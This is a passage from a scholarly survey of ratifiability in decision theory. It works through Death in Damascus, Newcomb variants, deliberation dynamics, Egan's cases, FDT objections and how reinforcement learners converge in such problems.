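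Halpern agrees with Joyce that the agent should take the act that is best by causal decision theory, and if she regrets it afterwards, "so be it". On this view, the lack of a ratifiable act is not a serious problem, though Halpern acknowledges that it remains one for people who think rationality requires ratifiability.

Weirich offers a weaker requirement, which is that no other option *opposes* the act. Some act in every finite problem satisfies this, even without randomising. Option X opposes option Y if X would be better than Y on the supposition of Y, and no path leads from X back to Y. A path is a series of options, each at least as good as the one before it on the supposition of the one before it. Taking the blue box would be better on the supposition of red, but red would be better on the supposition of blue, so a path leads back and neither box is opposed.

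An unopposed option always exists when there are finitely many options. The agent can start with any option and, whenever another opposes it, move to that one. No path leads from the new option back to any she has already visited, so she must eventually reach one that nothing opposes. Under Weirich's rule, she then chooses the unopposed option with the highest value on the supposition that she chooses it. In Harper's version of Death in Damascus with the visit to her mother, and without a coin, both cities are unopposed. Staying is worth −95 on its own supposition and leaving −100, so Weirich's rule recommends staying, whereas Harper's theory gives no advice and Joyce's would allow either. But Weirich's guarantee also depends on a finite list of options. In the game of naming a number, *n* + 1 opposes *n* for every *n*, so no option is unopposed and his rule recommends nothing.

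## Can deliberation or learning arrive at a ratifiable act?

Halpern's theorem guarantees that a ratifiable act exists under his conditions, but it does not provide a way to find one. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Skyrms modelled deliberation as the agent's repeated revision of her own expectation of what she will do. In Joyce's account of the model, the agent begins each round by using her current probabilities to calculate the causal expected utility of every act. She then averages these utilities, weighting each by how likely she thinks she is to perform that act. Skyrms calls this average the status quo. She becomes more confident that she will perform the acts that are better than the status quo, and less confident about those that are worse. Because her acts are evidence about the world, this shift also changes her probabilities for the states, and therefore the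 expected utilities in the next round.

Many update rules fit this description. Joyce gives one example, known as Bayesian dynamics:

new P(a) = old P(a) × U(a) / status quo

The worst outcome must have utility zero. An act that is 20% better than the status quo then becomes 20% more probable.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, escaping Death is worth 10, meeting him in Damascus 0 and meeting him in Aleppo 5. Let *d* be the agent's probability of staying in Damascus. Death matches her odds, so *d* is also her probability that he will be there. Staying is worth 10(1 − *d*) and leaving for Aleppo is worth 10*d* + 5(1 − *d*) = 5 + 5*d*. If she begins undecided and follows the rule, her deliberation runs as follows.

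| Round | Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 6.60 |
| 3 | 0.364 | 6.36 | 6.82 | 6.65 |
| 4 | 0.348 | 6.52 | 6.74 | 6.66 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 6.60 | 6.70 | 6.67 |

Each round more than halves the distance between her probability of staying and 1/3. At 1/3, both cities are worth 6.67, so she has no reason to shift further. Staying with probability 1/3 is also the only ratifiable act in this problem, so deliberation leads her to it. If Death is equally bad in both cities, the same rule takes her to even odds in a single round. But an agent who starts out certain of one city stays certain, because multiplying a probability of zero never raises it.

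### Equilibria that do not attract

Halpern says in a footnote that Skyrms's process also converges under the assumptions of his theorem. But an equilibrium can exist even if deliberation does not move the agent towards it.

Deliberation can miss the equilibrium by taking steps that are too large. Suppose the agent in the table shifts her probability by 0.2 each round towards whichever city looks better. From 0.5 she moves to 0.3, where staying is worth 7 and leaving 6.5, so she moves back to 0.5 and keeps alternating between the two forever. Smaller steps near the equilibrium would prevent this.

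They would not help in a coordination game that Bell and colleagues describe. The agent and an opponent who uses the same odds each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. The ratifiable policies are *a* for certain, *b* for certain, and *a* with probability 1/3. If the agent's probability of *a* is above 1/3, *a* looks better and she drifts towards choosing it for certain. If it is below 1/3, she drifts towards *b*. Deliberation therefore converges to a ratifiable act, but it reaches the mixture only if she starts there. An agent who starts at 0.3 ends up with *b* and gets 1, when both players choosing *a* would have given her 2.

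In another of their games, the process does not converge. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who again plays each move with the same probability as she does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. All of Halpern's assumptions hold, and the only ratifiable act is to play each move with probability 1/3. Suppose she starts with 40% on rock and 30% on each of the others, and applies Bayesian dynamics after adding 10 to every payoff so that the lowest is zero. After five rounds she has 55% on paper. After eight she has 69% on paper and less than 4% on rock. Near the even mixture, her distance from it grows by about 30% a round. Because a draw is so much better than a loss, a move looks attractive when the opponent is likely to make it too, so any small lean grows. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. So if the footnote means that deliberation reaches a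 ratifiable act from any starting point, it is not true of every rule that fits Skyrms's description.

### Egan's counterexamples

Where deliberation does converge, some causal decision theorists use the equilibrium to defend their theory against Andy Egan, who argued in 2007 that CDT gives plainly bad advice in several cases. These include Murder Lesion and the Psychopath Button. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) supplies numbers for the second case. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −100, and leaving the button alone at 0. He thinks it only 5% likely that he is a psychopath, so pressing has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and CDT seems to tell him to press. Yet if he presses, he should be 95% confident that he is a psychopath and about to die. Egan took the common intuition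 that Paul should refrain as evidence against CDT.

Joyce replies that the theory does not tell agents to act on their initial probabilities if they have unused free evidence. He compares Egan's agent to a blackjack player who is free to look at her face-down card. Asking for another card might have the higher expected payoff given the cards she has seen, but it would be foolish to ask before looking. Paul also has unused evidence. When he notices that pressing looks best, he should become more confident that he will press, and so more confident that he is a psychopath. If he keeps taking this into account, he ends at a probability of 1/22 that he will press. His probability of being a psychopath is then 1/22 × 0.95 + 21/22 × 0.05 = 1/11, and pressing is worth 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0, the same as refraining.

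Joyce adds that in some versions of these cases, the agent's preferences carry no such evidence. In one version of Murder Lesion, a device in the agent's brain might switch to the lesion state at random at the moment of choice. Noticing that she prefers to shoot then gives her no evidence about the lesion. At the initial probabilities, CDT recommends shooting, and Joyce thinks this is the right advice.

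Frank Arntzenius had already proposed in 2008 that deliberation should end in such an equilibrium, but he and Joyce disagree about what the agent may do once she reaches it. Arntzenius holds that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting her decision, a principle he names after Édith Piaf. He therefore has Paul make a mixed decision to press with probability 1/22. Given that Paul has made this decision, pressing and refraining are both worth 0, so he has nothing to regret. Joyce would let Paul press, refrain or randomise at any odds, even if Paul could foresee regretting it, just as he does with the agent in Murder Lesion. Joyce also denies that CDT needs a new principle to make agents deliberate, because the requirement to use all freely available evidence already does so.

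Plommer argues that Arntzenius's regret-free decision is often unavailable. In his main example, a game-show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects the contestant not to open, and she gets an extra $10 if she opens box A. At equilibrium she opens A with probability 11/20, and each box is worth $55. If the host can foresee only her odds, randomising with these odds is also worth $55 and is ratifiable. But if he can foresee which box she will actually open, she is certain that it will not contain the $100, so randomising is worth only 11/20 × $10 = $5.50. Under the same beliefs, taking either box outright is still worth $55, so she would rather not randomise.

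Paul's case is similar if pressing is evidence of psychopathy even when it results from a mixed decision. His mixture gives him a probability of 19/440 of being a psychopath who presses and 1/440 of being a healthy man who presses. It is therefore worth about −4.3, which is worse than pressing or refraining outright. (If he could randomise in a way that had no connection with his mental health, the mixture would be worth 0, as Arntzenius assumes.)

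The objection also counts against Joyce's claim that every mixture is permissible, though not against his view of the pure acts. Plommer accepts Joyce's argument for the equilibrium probabilities. Someone who believes she maximises causal expected utility cannot consistently expect to perform an act she thinks inferior. If no pure act is ratifiable, she avoids this inconsistency only when the acts look equally good to her.

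Paul still has to get from the equilibrium to an act. If he sees his hand moving towards the button, he should become more confident that he will press, and any increase above 1/22 makes refraining look better. Joyce says that this will draw an agent back to the equilibrium while she can still revoke her choice, and that once she can't, she has only her equilibrium beliefs to go on. But an agent usually has some sign of what she is doing before her choice becomes irrevocable. Plommer concludes that she must either keep her equilibrium beliefs until it is too late to change course or carry out a decision she has come to think inferior, and he is not comfortable with either option.

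### The price of a random coin

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) objects to the equilibrium itself. In its version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and Death predicts perfectly, including the output of any randomising procedure in the agent's head. If she stays with probability *p*, CDT values staying at $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) and fleeing at $1,000,000 × *p* − $1,000. These are equal at *p* = 0.5005, so Joyce's procedure leaves her 50.05% likely to stay and 49.95% likely to flee, with each option apparently worth $499,500.

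Someone now offers her a coin whose fall Death cannot predict, as in Ahmed's objection to CDT. In this version, the coin costs $1. She knows that she will certainly die without it, and that tossing it would give her a 50% chance of surviving. But CDT values the coin at the average of the two cities' values minus the dollar, or $499,499. This is $1 less than the value of either city, so she declines.

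She would refuse the coin wherever her deliberation stopped, because at any probabilities the better of the two cities is worth at least as much as their average, and the coin is worth a dollar less than that average. Yudkowsky and Soares call the refusal "wildly irrational". An agent who follows their own theory asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, counting its effects on anyone who predicts that procedure. She buys the coin if she can, and otherwise accepts that Death will find her and saves $1,000 by staying.

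Joyce does not discuss the coin, but his treatment of very strong correlations suggests a reply. Suppose that in Murder Lesion nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone who refrains lacks it. Shooters then almost always miss, so shooting may seem foolish. Joyce answers that those who refrain almost always pass up an excellent chance to kill the tyrant, and that the two risks balance at equilibrium. A causalist can similarly say that Death's appointment book is already written and that one of the two cities is safe. The coin can only send the agent to one of these cities, and she could go to either without paying for the coin.

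This explains why she thinks the coin adds nothing, but it is a weaker defence than causalists have in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. Neither city is better than the coin in every case. If Death is in Damascus, for instance, staying is fatal and the coin gives her an even chance of survival. Her case for refusing therefore depends entirely on her equilibrium probabilities, which put the chance that Death is in Damascus at about even. She uses them to evaluate each city as though her going there were no evidence of where he is, even though she is certain that he will be wherever she goes. Joyce accepts this because he thinks an agent should ignore what her acts merely indicate about things she cannot change.

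### Whether self-knowledge removes the dependence

Some evidential decision theorists argue that careful deliberation removes this conflict, because an agent who knows her own mind gets no further evidence from her act. Ellery Eells developed this argument, known as the "tickle" defence, in the 1980s. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss it in connection with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

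But an agent who loves smoking can presumably feel the urge to smoke, known as the tickle. Suppose that only people with the lesion have this urge. Once she has noticed it, she should be 99% confident that she will get cancer whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, so EDT recommends smoking. The defence extends to Newcomb's problem if the predictor relied only on beliefs and desires that the agent can observe in herself. The probability that the opaque box is full is then the same whichever option she takes, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. In such a case the act that is best at her present probabilities is also ratifiable, since supposing that she chooses one act or another doesn't change the probabilities of the states. Simon Huttegger defended this argument in 2023, using models of deliberation like Skyrms's.

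Whether the defence works depends on how the correlation arises. Joyce distinguishes several possibilities for Murder Lesion. If the lesion affects the choice only through the agent's current beliefs and desires, then once she knows these, her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion. If the lesion causes the act directly, or keeps influencing her as she deliberates, the act can still be evidence. Joyce assumes that some correlation survives at equilibrium, because otherwise Egan's case would lose its point. The correlation is clearer still if Death foresees the act itself, since the agent then learns where he is by seeing where she has gone, however much she already knows about her own mind.

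Yudkowsky and Soares give a case in which even perfect self-knowledge makes no difference to what EDT recommends. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if the rumour is false and she will pay, or it is true and she will refuse. If she follows EDT, she reasons on receiving the letter that paying would mean the house is sound and refusing would mean it is infested, so she pays, even though paying does nothing about termites. Knowing her own desires does not remove the correlation between her choice and the state of the house, because the letter creates it.

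They add that ratification would not stop her from paying either, since she would still pay if she knew that she was going to. That is true if she lets the probability of termites vary with each act she considers, but not under Harper's test, which keeps that probability fixed while she compares her options. If she supposes that she will pay, there are no termites, and she would do better to keep her $1,000. If she supposes that she will refuse, there are termites, and paying would only add to her loss. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable act.

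They also object more generally that the tickle defence makes EDT recommend taking both boxes by driving the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero, at which point she can no longer calculate an expected utility conditional on one-boxing. Following a 2007 paper by Joyce, they argue that EDT cannot be the correct theory of choice if it gives good results only when someone has already identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will perform it.

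### Learning from rewards

An agent could also arrive at a policy by trial and error, without thinking about ratifiability. Bell and colleagues study "value-based" learners, which estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every situation that the learner keeps encountering. They assume that the learner becomes greedy, meaning that its chance of taking an action with a clearly lower estimate goes to zero, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges.

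If the policy settled on one action while another would earn more under that same policy, a learner that kept trying the other action would eventually discover this and switch. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability with which the learner one-boxes. Two-boxing earns 5 more whatever that probability is, so a learner that converges ends up two-boxing and earns 5 a round, although consistent one-boxing would earn 10.

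For a learner that stops exploring, Bell and colleagues prove only that all the actions it still takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the learner could get stuck on one-boxing because it no longer tries the alternative.

The theorem also does not show that a learner will converge. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small and shrinking probability ε of trying another. In the symmetric Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly between the two cities. An epsilon-greedy learner never does this, so it cannot converge to that policy, and the theorem rules out convergence to any other. While the learner mostly stays in Damascus, its few trips to Aleppo go well, and its estimate for Aleppo rises above its estimate for Damascus. It then mostly goes to Aleppo, until its estimate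 for Damascus is higher again.

The share of time the learner spends in each city might still settle. For problems with a single situation, Bell and colleagues prove that if two actions each keep a lasting share, always taking one must be as good as always taking the other. This allows both cities in the symmetric case, where always going to either one earns 0. In the version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying earns 0, so the two cannot both keep a lasting share. The learner therefore cannot reach the ratifiable policy, which stays a third of the time, even as a long-run average.

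A softmax learner is better suited to mixing. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where *Q* is the action's estimated value and β is a temperature that falls over time. The learner chooses almost at random when the temperature is high, and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate when it is low. Bell and colleagues simulated such learners in the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, with at least 20,000 runs for each cooling rate. The learners reliably reached the ratifiable policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

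To show that slow cooling is not always sufficient, the authors constructed the Repellor Problem. It has three actions, and the expected reward of action *i* is

π(i+1) + 4 · 13³ · π(i) · (π(1) − ¼)(π(2) − ¼)(π(3) − ¼)

where π(*i*) is the probability of action *i*, the action after the third is the first, and the long second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of 1/3. Near this policy, the second term rewards each action in proportion to its own probability. An action that becomes slightly more likely therefore also becomes more rewarding, and the learner moves away from the even mixture. Further out, the second term vanishes and each action pays only in proportion to the probability of the next one. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner in this problem almost surely never converges, provided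 that it keeps exploring, uses the same learning rate for all actions and has a temperature that falls to zero.

The formula is continuous but not linear in the probabilities, so it violates Halpern's blending condition. The rock-paper-scissors game with heavy losses satisfies the condition, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners do not converge there either. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it. In the same game, epsilon-greedy learners cycled between moves, and the cycles kept getting longer. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that similar learning methods can fail to converge, although convergence is guaranteed in some classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games.

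### Learners that evaluate policies or predict themselves

These learners tend towards ratifiable policies because they estimate the value of each action under the policy they are currently following, and so never count the effect of a change in policy as part of an action's value. Bell and colleagues note that learners which assign values directly to policies typically converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider, which is one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

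An agent can also learn about itself along with everything else. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe "embedded Bayesian agents", whose hypotheses are about whole universes that include the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If it gives weight to universes in which another agent resembles it, its own choice becomes evidence about the other's choice. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, it can therefore expect its twin to cooperate if it cooperates, and reason as EDT does.

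Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* as a state in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with that of others. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if each agent gives positive probability to the true universe, which is called the "grain of truth" condition. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains other agents whose policies depend on their own hypotheses about everyone else. Much of the paper constructs a class of hypotheses rich enough to satisfy it.

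These equilibria differ from ratifiable policies because the ratifiability test holds the twin's behaviour fixed while the agent compares its options, whereas an embedded agent lets its prediction of the twin vary with each option. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium of this kind, although only defection is ratifiable. The equilibria are also only subjective. With a grain of truth, an agent's predictions become accurate about what happens under the policies that the agents actually follow, but its beliefs about actions it never takes may remain inaccurate, and those beliefs help determine which policy looks best. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true correlations requires further conditions.

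Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a learner on Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision under uncertainty that a single probability distribution cannot express. The agent considers a set of possible evaluations of each policy and picks the policy whose worst evaluation is highest. The visible box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. When the agent's policy was to one-box with probability *p*, a predictor of accuracy α forecast one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The agent one-boxed whenever α was above 0.55 and two-boxed below it, which is the best policy in each case.

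But the agent did not learn this from experience. Aryal and colleagues supplied it with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. Nor did its caution about worst cases matter, because it had no uncertainty of that kind about the problem. For each candidate value of *p*, it calculated an expected reward of

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

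and took the highest. Raising *p* increases this total exactly when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, that is, when α is above 0.55. The authors say that their agent one-boxes for a better reason than an evidential agent does, but an evidential agent comparing the same policies would make the same calculation. The result shows that an agent can find the best policy if it knows how the predictor responds to each one. It does not show that an agent could discover this response by trial and error.

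## Is a ratifiable act a sensible choice?

A value-based learner that converges in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem ends up two-boxing and earns half of what consistent one-boxing would. The gap comes from the way the value of a policy depends on *p*, the probability with which it one-boxes. Since the opaque box is full with the same probability, one-boxing is worth 10*p* and two-boxing 10*p* + 5, so the policy as a whole is worth

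p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

If the opaque box holds *M* when full and the visible box holds *T*, the whole policy is worth *T* + (*M* − *T*)*p*. This value rises with *p*, so the only ratifiable policy, *p* = 0, is also the worst one available. The best policy, *p* = 1, earns *M* − *T* more. With the usual prizes, the ratifiable policy earns $1,000 and the best one earns $1,000,000.

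### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Causal decision theorists do not think this gap shows that two-boxing is a mistake. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow (2020) accepts that an agent should be sorry to learn that she has taken both boxes, because this is bad news about what the predictor left for her. But on his view, two-boxers earn less because they had less to choose from, and they chose well from the options they had.

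Schwarz adds that in his problem of the white and black boxes, an agent who decides on black can be nearly certain that the white box contains a million dollars. She also knows that an adviser who had looked inside both boxes would tell her to open the white one, since it holds the larger sum. Schwarz thinks that opening the black box anyway is as irrational as one-boxing.

Defenders of one-boxing can reply that the predictor ignores whether the agent is rational. In Bell and colleagues' model, the reward depends on how likely the agent is to perform each act, not on her reasons. Someone who one-boxes out of habit or through a mistake in reasoning earns the same 10 as someone who follows EDT. The predictor therefore rewards one-boxing, which amounts to rewarding irrationality only if one-boxing is irrational, and that is the point in dispute. A predictor who paid people for believing a particular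 theory, whatever they chose, would be different, because he could make the followers of any theory rich or poor.

Bell and colleagues see Newcomb's problem as a simple version of their self-driving car example, where the charge of rewarding irrationality sounds odd. Drivers who cut in front of timid cars are responding to what they expect the car to do, not trying to punish good reasoning.

This reply leaves the causalist with most of her argument. She can still say, without mentioning irrationality, that the one-boxer could have had 15 and took 10, while the two-boxer could have had no more than 5 and took all of it. Her opponent counts the full box as part of what the one-boxing policy earns, while she counts it as something that was already there. They agree about the numbers in the table, so the difference in payoffs will not persuade anyone who already thinks the contents of the box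 should be held fixed. Other complaints about ratifiability are harder for causalists to set aside, because they arise even for someone who is happy to two-box.

### A weaker test

One could loosen the test so that one-boxing passes. Bell and colleagues call a policy *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes are equally good, which is the condition they proved for learners that stop exploring. Every pure policy, including one-boxing, meets this condition.

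A test that every pure act passes is little use as a guide. It can also exclude the best policy, as Bell and colleagues show with a problem that has two actions. If *p* is the probability of the first action, the expected rewards are

first action: 1 − 100(p − ½)²

second action: −100(p − ½)²

Both actions carry the same penalty for departing from even odds, and the first is always worth 1 more. A policy of taking the first action with probability *p* is worth *p* − 100(*p* − ½)². This is highest at *p* = 101/200, where it equals 0.505 − 0.0025 = 0.5025. At those odds the first action is worth 0.9975 and the second −0.0025, so the best policy is not even weakly ratifiable. An agent who follows it takes the inferior action in 99 out of 200 rounds on average.

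No other mixture is weakly ratifiable either, because the first action is always better by 1. Only the two pure policies pass the weak test. Always taking the first action is worth 1 − 25 = −24, and it is the only policy that also passes the ordinary, stronger test. Always taking the second is worth −25. An agent who insists on ratifiability therefore always takes the action that is better at the moment of choice, and gets −24 when she could have had about 0.5.

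### Choosing among several ratifiable acts

In other problems too many acts are ratifiable. When the agent plays Bell and colleagues' coordination game against an opponent who uses the same odds, three policies pass the test. Choosing *a* for certain is worth 2 and choosing *b* for certain is worth 1. Choosing *a* with probability 1/3 is worth

1/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 1 = 2/3

because both players choose *a* one time in nine and both choose *b* four times in nine. For any probability *p* of choosing *a*, the policy is worth 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)², and this happens to be lowest at exactly *p* = 1/3. The test therefore accepts the best policy in the game and also the worst.

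Harper's rule selects among ratifiable acts by their causal expected utility, which depends on what the agent currently expects to do. Skyrms considers an agent who begins 90% confident that the nice demon predicted she would do the first act. If the demon predicted her choice correctly, he rewards her with 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. The first act is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to her and the second 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so Harper's rule selects the act that will earn her 1 rather than the one that would earn her 2. The rule selects the first act whenever she is more than two-thirds confident that the demon predicted it. Deliberating in small steps does not help, because from the same starting point she only becomes more confident that she will do the first act.

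Schwarz mentions a rule that avoids this, which is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility *conditional on being chosen*. In the nice demon case, the two acts then have expected utilities of 1 and 2, so the agent takes the second. In the coordination game she takes *a*. If the best policy is ratifiable, the rule selects it.

The difficulty is that she needs some reason to become sure that she will do the second act. When she is 90% confident that the demon predicted the first act, she expects the second to earn her very little. Once she is sure that she will do the second, she is also sure that the demon predicted it, and the second act looks best. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, she changes her beliefs in response to evidence, namely that one act currently looks better than another. Schwarz calls the alternative "look-and-leap" and admits that the leap seems to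 involve a change of belief not based on evidence. He also observes that agents who leap to the best equilibrium generally do better than agents who move towards the nearest one.

The rule also brings back an evidential standard, since an act's expected utility conditional on being chosen is its EDT value. A causalist might hope that the two standards would come to agree by the end of deliberation, as some versions of the tickle defence suggest. Skyrms uses the nice demon to show that they need not. The agent is certain that the demon is right, so the EDT values stay at 1 and 2 throughout. If she ends up certain that she will do the first act, though, the CDT values are 1 and 0. Skyrms proves that the two theories cannot be made to agree from every starting point by any model of deliberation that is coherent and changes the probabilities of states conditional on acts continuously. (An agent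 is incoherent here if someone could sell her a set of bets, each acceptable to her at the time, that together guarantee her a loss.)

### An option worth one cent

Skyrms raised a more damaging objection in 1984. *Back to ratificationism?* illustrates it by adding an option to the problem of the white and black boxes. The agent may now decline both and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw that she would decline, he left both boxes empty.

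| Prediction | Open white | Open black | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $1 | $1,000 | $0.01 |
| Black | $1,000,000 | $2 | $0.01 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0.01 |

A pure act is ratifiable if it has the highest payoff in the row where the predictor predicts it. Opening the white box isn't ratifiable, because black would then pay $1,000. Opening the black box isn't either, because white would then pay a million dollars. Declining is the only ratifiable pure act, because when the predictor predicts it, both boxes are empty and declining pays a cent. Yet if the predictor is perfect, opening a box is certain to get the agent at least a dollar.

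The test goes wrong here because it doesn't require her to compare the dollar with the cent. She assesses declining only on the supposition that she declines, which is the only supposition on which the boxes are empty. Causalists can't give the answer they gave about Newcomb's problem, because CDT alone does not recommend declining to an undecided agent, and she ends up with the cent only because of the added requirement of ratifiability. If she thinks black and white equally likely and gives even a small probability to opening a box, opening the white box has a far higher causal expected utility than one cent.

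Schwarz proposes letting the agent mix acts. He argues that the options in a decision are themselves decisions, not overt acts. Someone who decides to go to Aleppo will have to hire a horse and tell her friends, and she may never arrive, so she should evaluate deciding to go rather than just being in Aleppo. If the options are states of decision, Schwarz thinks it is natural to include states of indecision too. These states, in which the agent remains unsure between two acts, behave like mixed acts.

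Suppose the predictor's forecast has the same odds as the agent's mixture. If she opens the white box with probability 0.999 and the black box otherwise, each box is worth about $999 and declining is still worth a cent. This mixture is ratifiable, and Harper's rule and the look-and-leap rule both rank it above declining, as long as she does not start out almost certain to decline.

Allowing mixtures removes the one-cent recommendation, but the ratifiable mixture is still worth far less than another available option, as in Newcomb's problem. An even mixture of the two boxes would be worth about $250,251, but it is not ratifiable, because if she adopts it, white is worth $500,000.50 and black only $501. The ratifiable mixture has to make white so likely that the million is hardly ever in it.

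The objection also applies to a modified version of Halpern's red and blue boxes. An infallible predictor puts $1,000 in the box he expects the agent to leave and $1 in the box he expects her to take. She may also decline both boxes and receive a cent, but if he foresees this, he leaves both empty. Without the added $1, taking either box for certain would pay nothing, and declining would be better. The acts have the following values.

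| Supposed act | Red | Blue | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $1 | $1,000 | $0.01 |
| Blue | $1,000 | $1 | $0.01 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0.01 |
| Half red, half blue | $500.50 | $500.50 | $0.01 |

Without a randomising device, declining is again the only ratifiable act. With one, the half-and-half act is also ratifiable and is worth about $500. A third ratifiable act, declining about 99.998% of the time and otherwise taking either box with equal probability, is worth only a cent, the same as declining. Deliberation in small steps will almost always favour the boxes, because an agent who thinks red and blue equally likely must be more than about 99.998% confident that she will decline before declining looks best.

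But a one-cent fee for the device would stop the half-and-half act from being ratifiable, just as it did without the option of declining, and declining would again be the only ratifiable act. The fee would therefore reduce what a strict ratificationist can expect from about $500 to one cent. Schwarz has a similar worry about his own solution. He asks what an agent should do if someone would severely punish her for being undecided, or if she dislikes leaving things open, and he does not claim to have an answer.

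### What ratifiability guarantees

Despite these cases, ratifiable acts have some appeal, and Skyrms proves a theorem that explains part of it. Suppose that an agent deliberates until she is certain which act she will perform, that this act has been ratifiable for some time leading up to that moment, and that the probabilities of states conditional on acts change continuously. Then the act maximises causal expected utility at the moment of choice.

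The proof is by contradiction. Once the agent is certain of her act, her current beliefs are the same as her beliefs on the supposition that she performs it. If some other act were better by those beliefs, by continuity it would already have been better on that supposition slightly earlier. So the chosen act would not have been ratifiable at that time, which contradicts the assumption. An agent who pursues a ratifiable act will therefore never find, as she acts, that another act is better by her own causal standard.

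That guarantee covers only her final beliefs, not how she came to have them. It also holds for the agent who declines the boxes for a cent, because once she is certain to decline, she is right to think that the boxes are empty and that she cannot do better.

Skyrms also treats ratifiability as a consequence of self-knowledge. Suppose an agent is about to receive some information and knows that she will then choose an act with maximal causal expected utility. She also knows which act she would choose after each possible piece of information, including how she would break ties. Skyrms shows that she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. If she would choose the same act after any of several pieces of information, it must be best given each of them, so it is also best given only that one of them will come. She will choose it in exactly those cases, so it is best on the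 supposition that she chooses it. The information may be only what she learns by thinking.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows that she maximises causal expected utility is already certain that she will two-box. The economist Robert Aumann used the same idea in 1987 to show that players who know each other to be rational in this way will be in a correlated equilibrium, which generalises Nash's equilibrium by letting players' choices depend on related private signals.

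The assumption is stronger than it looks. In Skyrms's "mean demon" case, an agent chooses between two acts and cannot randomise. She loses 50 if the demon correctly predicts the first act, 100 if he correctly predicts the second, and nothing if he is wrong. Neither act is ratifiable, so she cannot know both that she will maximise causal expected utility and how she will break ties. If she does not know how she will break ties, she can still know that she will maximise, but only if she gives the first act a probability of exactly 2/3, where each act has an expected loss of 33.3. Ratifiability is therefore clearly a condition on what a self-aware causalist can believe about her own choice, but it gives an agent with less self-knowledge no reason to prefer the cent.

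### Degrees of ratifiability

The cent looks attractive to a strict ratificationist because an act either passes the test or fails it, and an act that fails narrowly is excluded just like one that fails by a million dollars. Several philosophers have proposed comparing acts by how ratifiable they are instead. In *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) counts David James Barnett's *Graded Ratifiability* (2022) and Gallow's theory among these proposals. He notes that such theories can give advice in unstable problems, where strict ratificationism forbids every act.

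Gallow asks how much an agent would expect an act to improve on its alternative, on the supposition that she performs it. In a choice between *a* and *b*, the "improvement news" carried by *a* is

U(a | a) − U(b | a)

where U(*b* | *a*) is the causal expected utility of *b* on the supposition of *a*. An act with only one alternative is ratifiable if this number is not negative. Gallow recommends the act with the better improvement news, whether or not the number is positive.

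In the problem with the added cent, opening the white box carries improvement news of $0.99 when compared with declining, since it pays $1 on its own supposition. Declining carries improvement news of just $0.01. White also beats black, because a person who opens white does $999 worse than she could have done and a person who opens black does $999,998 worse. Gallow's theory always prefers an act that wins every such pairwise comparison, so it recommends white, although white is not ratifiable and declining is. She gets a dollar. (She would have got $2 from the black box, but she would also have left a million dollars behind.)

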